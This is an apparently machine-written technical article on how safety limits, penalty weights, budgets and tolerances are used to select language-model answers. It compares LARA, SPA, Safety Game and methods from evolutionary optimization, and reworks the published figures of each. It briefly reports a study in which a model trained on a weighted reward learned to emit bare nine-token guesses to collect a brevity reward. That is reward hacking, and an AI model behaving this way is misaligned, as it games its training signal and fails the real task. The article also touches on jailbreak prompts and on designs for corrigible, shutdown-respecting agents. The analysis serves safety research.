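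To test the method, they drew 10 answers to each of 80 prompts from a model trained their way and another 10 from a Safe RLHF model, then used the penalized score to pick one answer per prompt from each model. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 picks from their model safe, and 73 both safe and helpful. For the Safe RLHF model, the counts were 49 and 44. Because the same score was used for both models, the gap reflects the models that wrote the answers and is not evidence that the rectified penalty selects better than another rule would.

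A separate experiment comes closer to isolating the penalty. The researchers trained four models, combining either Safe RLHF's cost model or their own with either the adjustable multiplier or the fixed rectified penalty. Human evaluators judged these shares of the answers safe:

| Cost model | Adjustable multiplier | Fixed rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Pandit and colleagues' | 75.3% | 93.6% |

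Changing the penalty alone added 6.3 points, and changing the cost model alone added 11.3. The researchers drew the prompts from a collection they had built to expose weaknesses in existing cost models, so these differences may be smaller on other prompts.

Safe RLHF trains its cost model on labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe and on comparisons of which answer is more harmful. K answers give K labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, and Pandit and colleagues calculate that with about five answers the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above the threshold for "unsafe". They train their own cost model only on labels. On 1,000 test examples from Safe RLHF's data, Safe RLHF's cost model marked 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, and theirs marked 22. Theirs missed 8 of the 534 unsafe answers, while Safe RLHF's missed none.

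They also varied λ in training. With weights between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) stayed above the safety threshold. With a fixed weight of 30, every answer fell below it, but many were much less helpful. In selection from a fixed pool, once λ is large enough for a feasible answer to win, raising it further doesn't change the selection, because the rectified penalty for that answer is zero. In training, however, a larger weight also changes which answers the model learns to write.

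### Finding the price from a budget

Well before these penalty methods, researchers selected answers by combining separate models of quality and rule-breaking. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent with 23 rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." One set of models predicted which reply people would prefer, and another model predicted whether a reply broke a rule. Sparrow used both to rerank several candidate replies, half of them written with the help of a web search. Its training also used these models.

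Any such combination has to settle how much a predicted violation should count against predicted quality. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, calculates that exchange rate. The operator chooses a budget for average harm, and the method finds the λ that meets it:

1. **State the constraint.** LARA seeks the policy (the distribution of answers to each prompt) with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is at most τ. Here τ is a budget for the average over prompts and answers, not a cap on each one, and the cost c is a score that can be negative. A further term, with strength β, discourages the policy from straying far from the original model.
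2. **Move the constraint into the score.** For a given λ, each answer scores r − λc. The best policy is then the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. **Write down the dual function.** This is the best value that any policy can achieve at a given λ:

   g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_y exp((r − λc)/β)] + λτ

E_x is an average over prompts and E_y an average over the original model's answers. Instead of searching over all policies, we only need to find the one number λ that minimizes g.
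4. **Search for λ.** The slope of g is τ minus the expected cost of the reweighted policy, and it never decreases as λ grows. If the slope is negative, the policy is over budget and λ must rise; if it is positive, λ can fall. Binary search tries the middle of an interval, keeps the half that contains the answer and repeats. If the slope is not negative at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.
5. **Select answers.** For each new prompt, the system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

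Economists call the resulting weight, λ*, a shadow price. It measures how much the objective would improve if the operator loosened the budget by one unit.

The calculation assumes that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below τ. This assumption, called Slater's condition, ensures that minimizing g solves the original problem. If every policy's expected cost exceeds τ, no penalty weight can satisfy the constraint.

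Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small open models they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and harm. To find λ, they used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. As a precaution, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. This took about two minutes in all. λ* was 0.6 for Llama with a budget of −4, and 2.0 for Qwen with a budget of 0.8.

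Varying the budget for Llama shows how quickly the price can change:

| Budget τ for average cost | λ* | Average cost of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | budget cannot be met |

Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 increases the penalty weight λ tenfold, because few answers are left that lower the average cost further. An operator who picked λ by feel would be unlikely to guess such a large increase.

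The selected answers came in slightly under every achievable budget. Interpolating between the rows suggests that a weight of about 0.42, which is below λ*, would have met the budget of −4, although Chittepu and colleagues describe λ* as the point below which the constraint fails. The cautious percentile may explain the gap. An exact match would also be surprising because best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, while the theory describes a policy that samples answers in proportion to their reweighted probabilities.

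A test on 1,024 prompts compared LARA's best-of-20 for Llama with Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, two methods that retrain the model. SafeDPO trains directly on pairs of answers relabeled to favor safety. Publicly available reward and cost models, separate from the ones used for selection, rated the answers. LARA's answers were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best overall combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Without a penalty, best-of-20 returned very harmful answers, while a penalty weight of 2.0 reduced helpfulness and added little safety.

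GPT-4o-mini also rated the same answers from 1 to 10, but its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT tends to merge the two qualities. The correlation between its two ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. This could hide a real effect, but only if the more harmful answers gained about as much in GPT's ratings from being helpful as they lost from being harmful. The specialized models may also share some errors with the models that selected the answers, since both were trained on closely related data. The experiment shows that LARA meets its budget as measured by a cost model, but it is less certain that readers would notice the difference.

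LARA also has the weaknesses of any linear penalty. It cannot return an unsupported answer such as C, and a single answer can exceed the budget as long as the average does not.

### Large weights that imitate priority

LARA looks for the smallest weight that meets a budget. Other methods choose a weight so large that safety always wins.

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trains a model to put harmlessness or honesty before helpfulness without human labels. The model writes several answers to a prompt, rates each from 1 to 10 on both criteria and then writes an improved answer. The method keeps a prompt only if the model rates the improved answer above the others on both criteria. It then forms pairs of answers and ranks each pair lexicographically, so the safer answer wins and helpfulness decides ties. Finally, it trains the model to prefer the winners.

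To show that a single score can represent this order, they use:

u = λ · (safety score) + (helpfulness score)

The score reproduces the order if λ exceeds 2M divided by the smallest difference between two unequal safety scores, where M is the largest absolute helpfulness score. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, the smallest difference is 1 and M is 10, so any weight above 20 is enough. In fact, any weight above 9 is enough, because two helpfulness ratings differ by at most 9. A safety score with many decimal places would need a far larger weight because, as with tiny violations, the smallest difference could be much smaller.

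The stated goal is to meet a safety threshold before improving helpfulness, but the pairs follow strict priority. Coarse ratings make the priority less strict because they produce many ties.

The training loss weakens the priority further. It weights each pair by the difference between the two answers' total scores, with safety and helpfulness counting equally. If one answer is a point safer but a point less helpful than the other, the totals are equal and the pair has no weight, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the safer answer from that pair.

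SPA still did well in tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 9.62 to 9.90 for harmlessness and from 5.23 to 7.14 for helpfulness. A baseline that ranked answers by a weighted sum, favoring harmlessness nine to one, also reached 9.90 for harmlessness but only 6.17 for helpfulness. That baseline is not described as using improved answers, so SPA's extra point for helpfulness may come from its rewriting step and not from its priority order.

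A more elaborate construction comes from Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the simplest version of the problem, an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Nayebi gives it five separate utilities: deference to the person, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact on the world and usefulness at the task. The assistant maximizes their sum with weights α₁ to α₅, in decreasing order, which must satisfy:

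α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) · α₅

B is the maximum size of the task utility, and c_min is a constant between −1 and 0. The first condition ensures that waiting always scores higher than any other action. The deference term is +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, a difference of 2α₁ after weighting. Truthfulness can shift the total by at most 2α₃, impact by α₄ and the task by 2Bα₅. Requiring 2α₁ to exceed the sum of these shifts and halving both sides gives the inequality. Nayebi proves that under these conditions the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and pursues the task only within those limits.

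Deference and truthfulness take only the values +1 and −1 here, so moderate weights suffice for them. Impact varies continuously, and the condition on its weight divides by |c_min|, which plays the same role as the smallest violation in a pool of answers. If B and α₅ are 1 and |c_min| is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. If |c_min| is 0.01, the weight on impact must exceed 200, and the weights above it must rise too.

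Nayebi contrasts this design with methods that merge every norm into one learned score. The assistant still maximizes a single number, but the design measures each value separately and fixes the weights so that the order of priority holds.

A second theorem covers imperfect learning. The probability of failure is at most C times the total error, where C depends on the margin by which the weights satisfy the conditions. The weights in the example only just satisfy them, which makes C about 11, so with a total error of 0.05 the theorem guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 55%. Wider margins reduce C, but larger weights also magnify any error in the utilities they multiply.

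### Weighted sums and gates in training

Two studies from 2026 compare weighted sums with gates, which grant one reward only if an answer meets a separate condition. Both studies concern training, not output selection.

*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) trains a model to write a short hidden plan before it answers. The plan classifies the request as benign, a jailbreak or an attempt to extract protected text, and commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting. The gated reward adds 2 points for a safe answer with a correct plan but subtracts 0.5 for a safe answer with a wrong one. On Qwen2.5-3B, replacing a weighted-sum reward with this gated one cut successful jailbreaks from 24.0% to 11.6% and refusals of harmless requests from 11.0% to 2.0%.

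The gate makes the reward for a safe answer depend on a correct plan, which differs from putting safety before quality. An unsafe answer with a wrong plan receives 0 from the gate, which is more than a safe answer with a wrong plan receives. Other terms in the reward have to correct for this ordering.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study mathematics and programming instead of safety. In one experiment, they rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct answers and for answers shorter than 200 tokens, and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts. That share was 0.634 when they trained the model on correctness alone. It was 0.213 with a weighted sum of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, because the model learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. With a gate that rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the share was 0.581, and answers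 were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone.

Smaller weights did not reliably fix the problem. Another experiment gave the second reward for negative answers, which are rarely correct. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked for Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040.

The training algorithm causes this because it compares several answers to the same problem and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If none of the answers is correct, only the second reward differs between them, and rescaling cancels the effect of its weight, however small. On hard problems, the model therefore learns to pursue only the second reward.

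The weighted sum that failed in training avoids that failure when a system uses it to select from a finished pool, where it is equivalent to strict priority. With rewards of 0 or 1, weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and use brevity only to break ties.

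## Relaxed limits: tolerances and randomized ranking

A penalty allows an answer slightly over the cap to win, but the operator has to decide how much extra quality makes up for a given violation. A relaxed rule avoids that decision by keeping the priority order of feasibility-first selection and ignoring violations up to a tolerance, ε, which has the same units as the violation.

### The ε-level comparison

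Takahama and Sakai define the rule as a comparison between two solutions. For answers, where higher quality is better, it runs:

1. If both violations are at most ε, the answer with the higher quality wins.
2. If the two violations are equal, the answer with the higher quality wins.
3. Otherwise, the answer with the smaller violation wins.

At ε = 0, the first case covers only feasible answers, so the rule gives Deb's feasibility-first order, apart from exact ties. At infinite ε, the first case covers every pair, so the rule ignores the constraint and becomes plain best-of-N. Between these extremes, the example pool gives three rankings:

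| Tolerance ε | Ranking | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 0.06 | C, D, R, B, A | C |
| 0.06 to just under 0.50 | B, C, D, R, A | B |
| 0.50 or higher | A, B, C, D, R | A |

The changes come at 0.06 and 0.50 because those are the violations of B and A. Any ε below the smallest violation in the pool gives strict priority, without the very large weight that a penalty may need.

The size of B's lead in quality doesn't matter. With ε = 0.06, B would still beat C if its quality were 5.6 instead of 8. Under a rectified penalty, that lead of 0.1 would outweigh B's violation only if λ were below about 1.7. A tolerance therefore limits how much violation the system accepts, but doesn't require a worthwhile gain in quality in return.

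For a single selection, a tolerance of ε has the same effect as raising the cap from τ to τ + ε. An answer's violation is at most ε exactly when its judged risk is at most τ + ε, and above that level, sorting by violation gives the same order as sorting by risk. An operator who announces a cap of 0.10 but applies a tolerance of 0.06 therefore gets the same choices as feasibility-first selection with a cap of 0.16, exact ties aside. Takahama and Sakai state as a general theorem that the best solution under the ε-level comparison is also the best solution to the problem with the limit relaxed by ε.

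An older version of the rule scores how well a solution satisfies the constraints, from 0 to 1, and treats every solution that scores at least α as good enough. *Constrained Optimization by Applying the α Constrained Method* (Takahama and Sakai, 2005) combines it with a different search algorithm. The older version suits a judge that scores safety instead of risk.

### How search algorithms shrink the tolerance

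Having both a cap and a tolerance is useful when the tolerance changes over time. Evolutionary algorithms typically start with a large tolerance ε and reduce it to zero before they finish.

The main reason is equality constraints, which require some quantity to take an exact value. A random design almost never meets one, so at first the whole population may be infeasible. A tolerance widens the target, and the algorithm then narrows it. Takahama and Sakai write that many other problems don't need this, and that ε can usually stay at zero throughout. For problems with equality constraints, their basic schedule is:

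ε(t) = ε(0) · (1 − t/T)^p, while t < T

ε(t) = 0, from then on

Here t is the number of generations so far, T is the generation at which the tolerance ends, and p controls how quickly it falls. With p = 5, the tolerance halfway to T is 1/32 of its starting value. The starting value, ε(0), is the violation of the solution one fifth of the way down the initial population, sorted from smallest violation to largest. In a population of 40 this is the eighth smallest violation, so eight solutions count as acceptable at the start. A lower starting value leads to feasible solutions sooner but makes the search less reliable at finding the best one, while a higher value slows the search.

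Another version skips ahead in the schedule when the population's violations are falling faster than planned. On four problems with equality constraints, with 25 runs each, both versions reached the same best value every time.

A recent schedule takes ε from the current population at every step. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RDEx-CSOP*, describe an algorithm that entered a 2025 competition in numerical optimization. It keeps a group of N elite solutions, sorts them by violation and sets ε to the k-th smallest, where

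k = 0.8 · N · (1 − share of the budget used)²

rounded down, but never below 1. The group shrinks from 600 solutions to 4 during the run. At the start k is 480, so four fifths of the group count as acceptable. Halfway through, k is 60 out of about 302. Once the algorithm has used 80% of its budget, ε is zero. It can reach zero earlier, because the k-th smallest violation is zero as soon as k of the solutions are feasible.

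On 28 problems with 25 runs each, RDEx-CSOP scored 53,680.5 points, ahead of three other algorithms with 49,155, 30,545 and 28,805.5. Most of the lead came from speed. The quality of the final solutions did not differ significantly across the four, and the last-placed algorithm scored slightly higher in the constraint category. The four also differ in how they generate solutions, so the result can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

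Some problems call for a tolerance that can rise again. Fan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *An Improved Epsilon Constraint-handling Method in MOEA/D for CMOPs*, study problems with several objectives in which wide infeasible regions surround small feasible ones. A population that has settled in one feasible region may have to cross infeasible ground to reach a better one. Their method watches the share of feasible solutions:

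- While the share is below a chosen level, ε shrinks by a fixed percentage each generation.
- When the share reaches that level, ε jumps above the largest violation found so far, which switches the constraint off for the time being.
- After a set generation, ε is zero.

### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, relax the priority of feasibility by chance instead of by a tolerance. Their procedure sorts a population as follows:

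1. Put the solutions in random order.
2. Go down the list comparing neighbors, and swap two neighbors if the lower one wins.
3. If both neighbors are feasible, compare them on quality. If either is infeasible, compare them on quality with probability P and on violation otherwise.
4. Repeat until a complete pass makes no swaps or the number of passes reaches a set maximum.

At P = 0 this is strict priority, and at P = 1 it ignores the constraint.

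The idea came from an analysis of penalties. In the example pool, a rectified penalty with a weight below 2.27 ranks all the answers by quality, which Runarsson and Yao call underpenalization. A weight above 117 ranks every feasible answer above every infeasible one, which they call overpenalization. Only weights between these values combine quality and feasibility.

Runarsson and Yao argue that a good search needs a balance between too light and too heavy a penalty, both of which did badly in Deb's welded beam tests. Too heavy a penalty discards infeasible solutions that could serve as "bridges" between separate feasible regions. They count ranking every infeasible solution below every feasible one as overpenalization. A penalty weight could in principle strike the balance, but the range of useful weights depends on the problem and changes with each generation. With stochastic ranking, the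 user sets the probability P that quality alone decides a comparison, instead of choosing a weight. They keep P below one half because the final solution has to be feasible.

They tested the method on 13 problems, with 30 runs each, and changed only the selection step of a standard evolutionary algorithm. With P = 0.45, it found the optimum in every run on six problems. With P = 0, which is strict priority, it did worse on six problems and about the same on the other seven. Four of the six problems where it did worse have equality constraints, and a fifth has a feasible region made up of many separate spheres. Infeasible solutions are most useful in these conditions because they can lead the search to better feasible ones.

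The same algorithm with a penalty that grew over time did worse than stochastic ranking by every measure on ten of the 13 problems. But stochastic ranking is also sensitive to its setting, P. Raising P from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the best solutions on most problems, but on one problem only 6 of 30 runs found a feasible solution.

The method is still used. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to training by trial and error and derives a bound on the bias that the random comparisons introduce.

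### Experiments comparing the rules

Since most of these algorithms differ in more than one respect, the most useful comparisons hold the search method fixed. Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, put four rules into the same simple algorithm, with a population of 20. They ran it 30 times on each of 14 problems whose objectives or constraints could change during the run. The penalty had a fixed weight of 2.5. The table gives the average error on four of the problems, where lower is better, at the middle of three settings for how much the constraints change:

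| Problem | Deb's rules | ε-level comparison | Stochastic ranking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G24_1 (fixed constraints) | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.714 |
| G24_3 (changing constraints) | 0.148 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.197 |
| G24_5 (changing constraints) | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.162 | 1.955 |
| G24_7 (changing constraints) | 0.247 | 0.264 | 0.204 | 0.704 |

Deb's rules and the ε-level comparison performed similarly throughout and differed significantly in only three cases. According to the study's text, the ε-level comparison did better in those three, but the study's tables show a lower error for Deb's rules in all of them (0.148 against 0.179, for example).

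The penalty had the highest error on most problems, partly because of how the study measured error. When the best solution in a population was infeasible, the researchers used the worst solution's error instead, and the penalty often favored infeasible solutions. On G24_1, the penalty had a feasible solution 72% of the time, compared with 100% for the other rules. But searches using the penalty came very close to the optimum about as often as those using Deb's rules or ε. The researchers also used the same penalty weight for every problem, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a well-tuned penalty would perform.

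Stochastic ranking tended to be fast when it succeeded, but it succeeded less often than the other methods. On one problem with fixed constraints, it never came close enough to the optimum to count as a success. Deb's rules and the ε-level comparison succeeded 74% of the time on that problem, and the penalty succeeded 68% of the time.

Fan and colleagues found much clearer evidence for a relaxed rule. They compared their adjustable ε with Deb's rules, stochastic ranking, an ε that only shrinks, and an ε tied to the average violation, all built on the same framework. Theirs was significantly better on all 14 test problems and on the design of a robot gripper. They had built the 14 problems to have large infeasible regions because they considered Deb's rules good enough for the older test sets.

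The two studies are compatible. In the first, up to half of the search space was feasible, and a tolerance brought no clear benefit. In the second, feasible solutions were hard to reach, and a tolerance helped a great deal. That benefit depends on a feature of search that most answer selection lacks, so it usually doesn't justify relaxing a system's safety limit when few of its answers are safe.

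### Why a search can keep what a selector should not return

A search keeps an infeasible solution for the descendants it may produce, and outputs only the final solution. The schedules above all set ε to zero before the search ends, and RDEx-CSOP returns the best feasible solution it has found. Runarsson and Yao never reduce P to zero, but they count only feasible solutions in their results.

A system that draws one pool and returns one answer has no later generations, so it is already at the stage where these algorithms set the tolerance to zero. B has no chance to produce safer descendants, so returning it gives the user an answer with a judged risk of 0.16.

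Some rules that make sense in a search look odd when applied to answers. The method of Fan and colleagues would switch off the safety limit on prompts where most answers are already safe, even though there is least reason to relax it there. Stochastic ranking with P = 0.45 would let B beat C in 45% of their direct comparisons. A would beat C equally often, although A's violation is more than eight times B's, because the probability doesn't depend on the size of the violation. Repeated selection from the same pool could also return different answers, which would make the system hard to audit.

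The numerical experiments also show the effect of a tolerance that remains at the end. Researchers usually replace an equality constraint with a very narrow band around the required value. On one standard problem the best known cost is 5126.498, but Runarsson and Yao's algorithm reached 5126.497 and Takahama and Sakai's reached 5126.49671. Both got below the best known cost by using the width of the band. If riskier answers tend to score higher on quality, a selector with a permanent tolerance will likewise often return answers with risk between τ and τ + ε. If that is acceptable, the operator should raise the cap openly. An unreliable judge does not justify a tolerance either, and may be a reason to tighten the cap.

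The analogy with search returns when the system revises its drafts before releasing one. Such a system could work in four steps:

1. Set aside the best answer that already passes the cap.
2. Choose which drafts to revise using a positive ε, so that a promising near miss stays in play.
3. Judge every revision afresh, and shrink ε with each round.
4. Set ε to zero for the final choice, which includes the answer from step 1.

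In the example pool, a system with an ε of 0.10 in the first round would select B for revision. Suppose the model reduces the quantities in B's experiment and adds a warning to wear goggles, giving the new version a quality of 7.5 and a judged risk of 0.08. The new version passes the cap, and its quality is two points higher than C's. If the revision fails, the system can still use C. A system that applied strict priority from the start would have revised C instead.

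This works only while the drafts stay private. Text shown to the user as the model writes it is already delivered, and so is an agent's action once it has run. An agent's proposed action is still a draft, and a guardrail that sends it back with an explanation is running a short search. It is uncertain how far the numerical results apply to such loops, because a mutation usually changes a few numbers slightly, while a language model may repair an answer in one step or introduce a new problem as it rewrites. In some cases the harmful part is the whole point of the answer, so keeping a near miss doesn't help find an acceptable one.

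### A tolerance on differences can cycle

Because judges are unreliable on close calls, it is tempting to treat any two answers with nearly the same violation as tied and let quality decide. This sounds like the ε-level comparison, but it can produce a circle. Take three answers and treat gaps in violation of up to 0.05 as ties:

| Answer | Violation v | Quality q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.04 | 2 |
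| Z | 0.08 | 3 |

Y beats X because their violations differ by only 0.04 and Y has higher quality. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because X's violation is 0.08 lower, which is too much to ignore. No answer beats both of the others. No single score can represent the rule either, since X would have to score below Y, Y below Z, and Z below X.

The psychologist Amos Tversky analyzed rules of this kind in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), calling them lexicographic semiorders. They are semiorders because small differences on the first criterion don't count. He found that some people's choices between gambles form such cycles when the chances of winning differ only slightly from one gamble to the next.

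A program's result depends on the order in which it compares the answers. If it compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, it returns Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it returns X, and if it starts with X and Z, it returns Y. In a longer list, small increases in violation can add up. Suppose eleven answers have violations of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 0.40, and each has higher quality than the one before. A program that keeps the best answer so far and compares it with the next will return the answer with a violation of 0.40, even though it never accepts an increase of more than 0.04 at once.

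The ε-level comparison avoids this because it measures every violation from the fixed cap instead of from the other answer. It amounts to replacing each violation of ε or less with zero, leaving the others unchanged, and sorting by violation, then quality. RDEx-CSOP makes this substitution explicitly. Each answer's violation and quality values stay the same whichever answer it is compared with, so the sort can't produce a cycle. With ε = 0.05, X and Y both count as having no violation and Z keeps its 0.08, so the ranking is Y, X, Z. The drawback is an abrupt change at ε, where a violation of 0.049 is ignored but one of 0.051 counts in full.

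Comparisons based on differences can also be designed to avoid circular rankings. In *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that Deb's rules misjudge high-quality solutions that are slightly infeasible. Their method grades the differences between two solutions in quality and in constraint violation, then adds the grades. They choose the boundaries between grades so that the comparison agrees with a single score for each solution, which rules out circular rankings. In the version they work out in detail, however, any feasible solution still beats any infeasible one, and quality is traded against violation only when both solutions are infeasible.

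Another remedy is to return the highest-quality answer whose violation is within 0.05 of the lowest in the pool. For X, Y and Z, the lowest violation is 0, so X and Y qualify and the rule returns Y. The choice no longer depends on the order of comparisons, but it does depend on which other answers the model drew. Without X, the lowest violation is 0.04, so Z also qualifies and the rule returns Z, whose violation is twice Y's.

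Pairwise comparisons can also cycle when an operator uses judged risk to choose between passing answers of nearly equal quality. A safer procedure is to find the highest quality among the answers that pass the cap, keep the answers within, say, half a point of it, and return the one with the lowest risk. The result also depends on which answers are in the pool, but it is always within the cap.

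## A limit on each answer or a budget over many

A tolerance moves the limit on risk, but the system still tests each answer against that limit separately. An operator could instead set a budget for average risk, so that one answer may exceed it if others stay far enough below. LARA's penalty similarly keeps the average harm score within a limit without limiting any single answer.

Suppose the operator of the example pool allows an average judged risk of 0.10. The system can then return B with probability 0.571 and D otherwise, which uses the whole budget:

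0.571 × 0.16 + 0.429 × 0.02 = 0.10

| Policy | Mean quality | Mean judged risk | Answers over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C every time | 5.5 | 0.09 | 0% |
| B or D at random | 6.29 | 0.10 | 57% |

If the judge is well calibrated, 1,000 answers chosen by this lottery would include about 100 unsafe ones, only 10 more than if C were chosen every time. But about 571 of the 1,000 answers would be B, which a cap of 0.10 on each answer would rule out.

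A budget also removes the abrupt change at the cap. If B's judged risk were 0.101, feasibility-first selection would still return C, while the budget would allow B 98.8% of the time. A budget never lowers quality compared with a cap of the same size, because any policy that keeps every answer under 0.10 also keeps the average under 0.10.

The drawback is that an average may not show who bears the risk. A user who asks the same question three times has a 92% chance of seeing B at least once. A budget over all prompts, like LARA's, allows the risk to be even more uneven. If nine prompts in ten get answers with a risk of 0.02 and the tenth gets one with a risk of 0.80, the average is 0.098, but people who ask the tenth kind of question face most of the risk.

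### Safety Game

Safety Game, the selection method of Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, applies a budget to each prompt separately. Its structure comes from game theory, where an "adaptation-safe" player may change strategy to exploit an opponent only if the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the old one. Here the player is the language model, the opponent is a user whose intentions are unknown, and the old strategy is a fallback refusal. The method has four steps:

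1. **Score the candidates.** The risk score is the logarithm of the candidate's judged risk. The system gets a helpfulness score in the same way, by asking the language model whether the candidate answers the prompt well.
2. **Subtract the fallback's scores.** This leaves M, the gain in helpfulness over the fallback, and Δ, the extra risk.
3. **Find the best mixture.** A linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, chooses the probability π of returning each candidate:

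   maximize Σ πᵢMᵢ subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T

4. **Draw one answer** from the mixture, or return the fallback if no mixture meets the budget T.

Because the program has a single budget, it never needs to mix more than two candidates, as with B and D.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the program from a game that uses a bounded multiplier, μ:

maximize over π the minimum, over 0 ≤ μ ≤ β, of Σ πᵢMᵢ − μ(Σ πᵢΔᵢ − T)

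The minimum is at μ = 0 for a mixture within the budget, which means no penalty, and at μ = β for a mixture over it. The formula is therefore a rectified penalty with weight β, applied to the average risk of the mixture instead of to each answer. In the game, β sets the weight on the possibility that the user is malicious. Once β is large enough, the penalty gives the same result as the linear program. For the lottery between B and D, any β above 28.6 is enough, whereas a rectified penalty on single answers needed a weight above 41.7 to select C.

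One theorem shows that if no risk score is off by more than δ, a mixture that meets a budget of T − 2δ on the estimated scores also meets a budget of T on the true ones. The margin is 2δ because Δ is the difference between the candidate's score and the fallback's. If the candidate's score is too low by δ and the fallback's is too high by δ, Δ is too low by 2δ, and the average Δ can be too low by the same amount.

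An error of δ on a logarithmic scale multiplies or divides the risk by a fixed factor, so if each judged risk may be off by a factor of two, the operator has to tighten the budget by a factor of four. A judge that rates an answer's risk at 0.0001 when the true figure is 0.01 is off by a factor of 100, and the budget would have to allow for the worst such error in the pool.

Using logarithms also means that the budget limits the geometric mean of the risks, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the risks differ. The theorem is correct, but it therefore does not limit how many unsafe answers users receive. For example, if half the answers have a risk of 0.90 and half have a risk of 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.03, but 45% of the answers would be unsafe. In the example pool, limiting the geometric mean risk of a mixture of B and D to 0.10 would raise B's share from 57% to 77% and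 the ordinary mean risk to 0.128.

It also doesn't cover every way of running the method. For systems that must be deterministic, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest fixing the random seed or returning the most probable candidate. In the example, the second option would always return B, which has a risk of 0.16, and would never return D to offset that risk.

### What the SORRY-Bench comparison shows

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested the selection rule on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Each request has 16 existing responses, which people have labeled as complying or refusing. They gave several rules the same risk scores from Llama Guard, so that any difference in results would come from the rules. A second language model rated the refusals from 1, for a bare refusal, to 3, for one that explains the problem or offers a safe alternative.

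| Rule | Safe selections, of 440 | Expected rate of compliance | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest judged risk | 436 | 0.157 | 1.989 |
| Cap of 0.5, then most helpful | 284 | 0.180 | 2.021 |
| Cap of 0.1, then most helpful | 392 | 0.109 | not given |
| Safety Game, T = −5 | 436 | 0.011 | 2.005 |
| Safety Game, T = −2 | 419 | 0.155 | 2.107 |
| Safety Game, T = 0 | 262 | 0.397 | 1.950 |

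Their main claim is that Safety Game made 419 safe selections, compared with 338 for the best fixed cap, and that no cap could close the gap of 81. However, their table of caps lists 392 safe selections at a cap of 0.1. The higher figure fits the compliance rate beside it, since 48 unsafe selections out of 440 is 0.109. If 392 is right, the gap is 27. The number of safe selections was also still rising as the cap fell, and they tested no cap below 0.1.

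The two safety measures are also inconsistent. An expected compliance rate of 0.155 means about 68 unsafe answers in 440, but 419 safe selections leave only 21. The rate describes the whole mixture, and the count probably includes only the most probable candidate for each request. If so, a system that drew answers at random, as the method specifies, would give more unsafe answers than the count implies. By the expected rate, the cap of 0.1 was safer than Safety Game at T = −2.

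The result also depends on the budget, T, which Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tuned on a small sample for each task. With T = −2, the geometric mean of the mixture's risks can be at most about a seventh of the fallback's risk, so the fallback exceeds the budget. With T = 0, which allows no extra risk relative to the fallback on average, the method made fewer safe selections than a cap of 0.5 did.

In this test, a response counts as "safe" if people labeled it a refusal. A system that refused everything would get 440 out of 440, and choosing the response with the lowest judged risk came close. At T = −2, Safety Game's refusals scored higher for quality than that rule's (2.107 against 1.989), but it made 17 fewer safe selections. The better refusals are a real benefit, but the test doesn't measure whether a budget helps a system give substantive answers to risky but legitimate questions.

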